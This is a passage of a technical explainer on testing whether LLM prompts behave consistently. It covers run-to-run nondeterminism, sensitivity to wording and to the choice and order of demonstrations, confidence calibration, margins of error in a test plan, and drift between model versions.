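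Other researchers adjust a whole layer's activations instead of individual heads. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), Minder and colleagues found a single direction in one layer that controls how much the model relies on the prompt. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) estimates such a direction from the difference between a model's average activations with and without a conflicting passage. Adding a multiple of it to the activations moves the model towards the passage or towards memory.

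A fixed adjustment of this kind applies to every question, even those the passage does not answer. *TASK Memory* (2026) therefore chooses between two adjustments for each combination of stored note and question. One makes the model adopt the note, and the other holds the model back from adopting it. The note still has to be in the prompt. In a test by Jumle that the paper cites, models used a new fact cleanly at most 15% of the time when the adjustment was its only source, and 96% to 98% of the time when the prompt contained it.

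## Testing whether a prompt produces consistent behaviour

GPT-3's update rate of 85.4% describes one prompt and one version of a model. A developer who wants to rely on such a figure needs to know how far it would move if something changed. Testers use "consistent" in four senses, and a prompt can pass in one sense and fail in another:

- Repetition: the model gives the same answer when it receives exactly the same prompt again.
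- Wording: the answer survives a paraphrase of the question or the instruction.
- Demonstrations: the answer doesn't depend on which solved examples the prompt contains, or on their order.
- Model version: the prompt still works after the company updates or replaces the model.

### Running the same prompt again

A model normally picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely words come up more often. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable word and so give the same answer every time, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds that this holds "at least theoretically".

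Answers vary even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent identical prompts repeatedly. The number of distinct replies was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Small changes to the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In the lab's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating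 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, whose long chains of reasoning can diverge early.

People who run a model on their own machines can remove this variation. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the lab got 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests from a Qwen3 model, and 1,000 identical replies with its modified software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from its own version of this software, compared with 61.5% from the lab's. Users of closed models have less control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let them set the temperature.

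The effect of this on accuracy is less clear. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that should have been identical. But when *Validating Formal Specifications* ran GPT-5 three times on a software-testing task, every run scored close to 96%. For models larger than Llama 8B, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) typically found agreement scores above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement) across three runs at a temperature of 0.6.

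A steady average can also hide changes in individual results. In the GPT-5 test, the number of valid outputs was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 items.

Short factual answers should be among the steadier outputs, because they contain few words that could change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly. In a conflict test, answers will therefore probably vary most on questions where the remembered answer and the passage's answer are about equally probable.

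Consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people compare chatbots' replies with experts' reference answers. DeepSeek's replies were nearly as consistent as Claude's (0.825 against 0.846), but the raters judged them to be much further from the reference answers.

### Rewording the question

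*Memory vs. Context?* reports the largest effect of wording on a conflict test. Each prompt stated a false capital and then asked for the capital in one of five ways. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered answer after "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but it did so 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and 71.0% of the time when "Of course" was removed. The 32-billion-parameter version gave the remembered answer 2.1% of the time with the question and 95.2% of the time with the "Of course" wording.

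The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80 percentage points, but its main text gives 95. The 80-point figure appears to come from a test of the Pythia models alone, in which some prompts had unrelated text between the false claim and the question. The 95-point figure comes from the test of five wordings on all 31 models, so it is the right one for the full set. The GPT-2 models shifted by only 7 to 16 points.

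These swings probably overstate what happens when a user rephrases a question in a chat. "Of course" changes more than the style, because it suggests that the answer is common knowledge, and the models were completing plain text without their usual chat format. Still, the result shows that testing one wording is not enough to call a model "resistant to context".

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more ordinary changes on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of change that left the correct answer the same. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost with the most harmful change of each kind:

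| Model | Typos and altered words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For most of these models, typos did far more harm than paraphrases. GPT-5 was the exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and some may have been clearer than the original questions. Having Claude reason step by step improved its accuracy but only slightly reduced the average loss from typos and similar errors, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

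Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the prompt and how much from question difficulty. The prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include run-to-run variation and are upper limits. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, which is a good reason not to choose between two models based on one prompt.

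Older models could do much worse. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best.

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) tested existing methods for predicting which wordings will fail and found that they performed poorly. In 132,000 prompt variations, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that prompts with higher average scores were also steadier when their style changed. The steadier prompts tended to use the subject's terminology and state explicitly what the model should do.

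### When the scoring causes the difference

Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring errors. A model may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise, and a new prompt can change the form without changing the answer. This problem occurred with Zhou and colleagues' base prompt, where few of the replies that contained the passage's answer matched it exactly.

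Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second language model judged the written replies. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

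The paper also states that Gemma-2's scores still spanned 17 points with the judge, which can't be right, because twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can be at most about 2.5 points apart. The figure may be a misprint for 1.7.

The argument holds better for averages than for individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27% at least one template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the verdict changed for 48%. The average barely moved because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

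Two wordings of a prompt can have the same update rate but fail on different questions, which matters to a user who needs one particular update to work. If each wording fails on 29 of 200 updates, both have an update rate of 85.5%. But if they have no failures in common, 58 updates succeed or fail depending on the wording.

### Which demonstrations, and in what order

In GPT-3's reading test, demonstrations from other datasets worked about as well as demonstrations from the dataset being tested. Si and colleagues report an average F1 of 77.2 for both, but their figures for the six datasets average 77.9 with the outside demonstrations. The gap was larger on some individual datasets. With the outside demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 3.6 points higher on RACE, a set of exam questions, but 1.7 points lower on a set about relations between entities.

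The answers in the demonstrations mattered far more in BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question has three options: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and a neutral one such as "Cannot be determined". The neutral option is correct for ambiguous questions, where the text does not settle the matter, but wrong for clear ones. GPT-3 saw eight demonstrations, except in the first row:

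| Prompt | Ambiguous questions correct | Clear questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| Balanced mixture | 96.8% | 76.0% |
| Ambiguous questions with stereotyped answers | 2.6% | 97.3% |
| Ambiguous questions with answers against the stereotype | 2.5% | 97.0% |
| Stereotyped answers plus an instruction to be fair | 96.6% | 51.5% |

Changing the demonstrations cut accuracy on ambiguous questions from 96.8% to 2.6%. GPT-3 favoured stereotypes almost equally whether the answers in the demonstrations went against the stereotype (a bias score of 23.6) or followed it (24.7). The likely reason is that no demonstration in either set had the neutral answer, so GPT-3 learned to pick a person every time and fell back on the stereotype where the text gave no reason to pick one.

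The instruction told the model to treat groups equally and to "choose the unknown option" when it lacked information. This corrected the model's answers to ambiguous questions but made it choose the unknown option too often, so accuracy on clear questions fell from 97.3% to 51.5%. The balanced demonstrations did better on clear questions and equally well on ambiguous ones. Si and colleagues did not report combining the two, so it is unclear whether the instruction also lowers accuracy when the demonstrations are balanced.

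If every demonstration in a prompt for updates takes its answer from the passage, a model may do the same even when the passage is irrelevant. GPT-3 did this after demonstrations with only relevant updates. Both the demonstrations and the test questions need to include irrelevant passages, because a test with only relevant ones will not reveal the fault.

The order of the demonstrations had a smaller and less predictable effect. WinoBias, the test of gender stereotypes, compares GPT-3's accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype with its accuracy on sentences that contradict one. Putting the demonstrations that contradict stereotypes last widened the accuracy gap from 8.1 points to 21.0. Putting the stereotyped demonstrations last widened it only to 13.2, although one might expect them to do more harm in that position.

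Si and colleagues could not explain this. They report only one result for each arrangement, so it is also unclear how much results would vary between two random orders. Balance still mattered more than order, since using only stereotyped examples of the harder type produced a gap of 51.0 points.

More demonstrations do not always make a prompt more robust. When GPT-3 had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, reducing the demonstrations from 16 to 4 lowered its accuracy from 83.5% to 78.2%. On PAWS, a harder set of pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, the same reduction raised accuracy from 73.7% to 80.5%.

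### Using confidence to decide which answers to trust

If some answers are unstable, a program can try to identify and withhold them. This selective answering needs a confidence score for each answer. Si and colleagues compared two scores on closed-book questions.

The first uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Multiplying them together would penalise long answers, so the score is their geometric mean:

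```
confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(1/N)

"Tom" 60%, "Wolf" 90%:   (0.6 × 0.9)^(1/2) ≈ 73%
```

The second score comes from repeated sampling. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one. If seven of the ten replies are "Tom Wolf", the confidence is 70%. This method needs ten times as many replies but works with services that don't provide probabilities.

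If confidence scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a score of 70% should be right. To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. This average is called the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

| System and questions | All answers correct | Most confident half correct | Most confident tenth correct | Calibration error |
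|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR-BERT, Natural Questions | 36.1% | 41.9% | 60.1% | 29.4 |
| GPT-3, probability, Natural Questions | 40.5% | 58.8% | 83.1% | 18.9 |
| GPT-3, sampling, Natural Questions | 40.2% | 62.0% | 77.0% | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, probability, TriviaQA | 73.8% | 88.5% | 95.4% | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, probability, HotpotQA | 29.8% | 47.6% | 68.1% | 25.0 |

GPT-3 was mostly overconfident, but its confidence scores still ranked answers well. On Natural Questions, 83.1% of its most confident tenth of answers were right, about twice the overall rate. Out of 100 questions, GPT-3 would get about 40 right and 60 wrong. If it answered only the half with the highest probabilities, it would get about 29 right and 21 wrong, avoiding 39 errors but losing 11 correct answers.

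Sampling was better for choosing the top half, and probability was better for choosing the top tenth. With ten samples, many answers probably tied at ten out of ten, so sampling could not rank them against each other.

Calibration did not improve with accuracy. Raising the number of demonstrations from 2 to 64 increased accuracy on Natural Questions from 37.0% to 42.8%, but calibration error rose from 11.7 with 2 demonstrations to 24.4 with 8, then fell to 13.4 with 64. A probability threshold chosen for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. The threshold also shouldn't be in the middle of the range without good reason, because probabilities there vary most between runs.

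*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers were more stable across prompts when the models were more confident. A tester with limited funds could therefore test paraphrases of low-confidence questions first.

### Confidence when a passage contradicts memory

GPT-3's scores came from questions without passages. When a passage contradicts what the model remembers, a low score may reflect the contradiction, or only that the edited passage is hard for the model to process. Edited passages usually lowered the T5 reader's confidence, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that a system might abstain in such cases.

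In their breakdown by type of reply, confidence on the training questions fell in 63.3% of cases where the reader kept its original answer and 69.9% of cases where it gave the passage's answer. Abstaining whenever confidence drops would therefore withhold successful updates on these questions at least as readily as failed ones. On new questions with unfamiliar answers, confidence fell more often when the reader kept its original answer (66.7%) than when it gave the passage's answer (52.0%). The measure was better at flagging replies that matched neither answer, where confidence fell in 77% to 87% of cases.

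The figures also show how often confidence fell, but not by how much. A working system has no unedited passage to compare with, so it would have to judge a single score. Longpre and colleagues add that abstaining replaces wrong answers with no answers, but doesn't fix the underlying fault, which is that the model ignores its passage. For a store of checked updates, asking the question with and without the passage is more informative. If the update should change the answer but doesn't, the program has found a failure, whatever the model's confidence.

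### A test plan with numbers

The first decision is how many questions to use. If the update rate is p and the test has n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

n = 200:      1.96 × √(0.854 × 0.146 / 200)     ≈ 4.9 points
n = 21,188:   1.96 × √(0.854 × 0.146 / 21,188)  ≈ 0.5 points
```

Si and colleagues used 21,188 questions, which gave a far more precise update rate than 200 would have. But the margin of error accounts only for which questions happened to be in the test, with the prompt and everything else fixed. Changing the format of the demonstrations moved the update rate by 60 points. After the first few hundred questions, money is better spent on varying the prompt than on adding questions.

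Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the error that comes from the choice of questions from the error that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Repeated runs reduce only the second. Suppose that out of 200 questions, a model always updates on 160, never updates on 18 and does so half of the time on 22. The expected rate is 85.5%, and the same 1,000 requests could go to either of these tests:

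| Test | Requests | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once | 200 | 4.9 points |
| 200 questions, five times | 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 similar questions, once | 1,000 | 2.2 points |

New questions improve an estimate of a single rate much more than repeated answers to the same questions do. Repeats are more useful for comparing two prompts or models on the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions then largely cancels out. In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can distinguish two models if they differ by at least about 11 points. That threshold falls to 8 points in a paired test, and to 2 to 4 points if the paired test also averages over repeated answers.

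The paired calculation needs only a count of the questions that changed:

```
margin = 1.96 × √( ( (gained + lost)/n − difference² ) / n )

Prompt A updates 171 of 200 answers, prompt B updates 180.
B gains 12 questions and loses 3. Difference = 9/200 = 4.5 points.

paired margin     1.96 × √( (15/200 − 0.045²) / 200 )  ≈ 3.7 points
unpaired margin                                        ≈ 6.4 points
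```

The paired test shows that B is probably better, while the unpaired one could not have told them apart.

A plan that tests the first three kinds of consistency could use the same 200 questions throughout:

| Part | What changes | Runs | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 1 | 200 |
| Repetition | Nothing | 4 | 800 |
| Wording | A new paraphrase in each run | 4 | 800 |
| Choice of demonstrations | A new random set in each run | 4 | 800 |
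| Order of demonstrations | The original set, shuffled again in each run | 4 | 800 |

This comes to 3,400 requests. The repeated runs are essential because, with one run per prompt, a difference between prompts could just as well be due to chance, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. In the example with 22 undecided questions, two runs of the same prompt can easily differ by 3 points, and about 21 questions would change outcome at least once in five runs. A similar number of changes across the baseline and four paraphrases, such as 25, would mean that the wording has little effect, while 60 would mean that it matters.

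For each part, the developer should record the average update rate, the lowest rate and the number of questions whose outcome changed. If users will write their own questions, the developer should plan for the lowest rate. If the program always sends the same template, the repeated runs and the choice of demonstrations matter more.

Making more requests reduces some measurement errors but not others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) classifies error from the choice of questions, the wording and the repeats as error that averages out with more samples. Error from the choice of model, temperature and scoring method does not average out, so results for each choice are best reported side by side. Saving the full replies lets the developer score them again by another method without paying for new requests.

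All 200 questions should be ones the model answers correctly without a passage, so that each tests a conflict. Unrelated questions and questions that the passage can't answer each need their own set. These sets may have to be larger, because one question in 200 is half a percentage point, which was GPT-3's entire drawdown with its best demonstrations.

Even if the model answers all 200 test questions correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of questions. At that rate, a service that answers 10,000 questions a day would make 150 errors a day.

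Finally, when a prompt wins a comparison, part of its lead is usually luck. The developer should set aside another 200 questions, leave them unused until the prompt is final, and report the final prompt's score on them.

### When the model changes or disappears

A prompt's results on one model may not hold for another. With the same kind of counterfactual demonstrations, text-davinci-001 updated far fewer answers than code-davinci-002, and its accuracy on PAWS was 42.4%, compared with 73.7% for code-davinci-002. Newer models are generally better at following instructions, but post-training had opposite effects on Qwen3 and one version of Ministral-3.

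A model can also change while keeping its name. *PromptResponse* cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy on tasks such as identifying prime numbers had changed over time. Even on the same day, two requests may reach different systems. While checking its results at temperature 0, *Clash of Languages* (2026) found from identifiers in the responses, called system fingerprints, that the provider was serving one model from two backends. Each backend's results were nearly repeatable.

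Developers can guard against some of this by requesting a dated model version, which many services offer, and logging the fingerprint where there is one. Romanou and colleagues, for example, used gpt-5-2025-08-07. If a language model marks the answers, developers should keep its version fixed too, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the model being tested.

Running the baseline set every week will then show most large changes. A weekly test at the 95% level also gives two or three false alarms a year, so the first response to a drop should be to rerun the test.

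A fixed version of a model is available only until the company withdraws it, as OpenAI did with all three GPT-3 models in Si and colleagues' conflict test. With downloadable weights, the developer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights and the software that runs them. For a closed model, the best protection is to keep the test and run all of it on the replacement before the old model shuts down, so that the developer can compare the two on the same questions.

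The replacement model will give different answers from memory, so the closed-book check has to come first. Some questions will drop out because the new model answers them wrongly without a passage. Others will no longer be conflicts because its training text already included the update. The developer should compare the two models on the questions that still qualify for both, then add new questions to bring the set back to 200. Demonstrations based on real changes need the same check.
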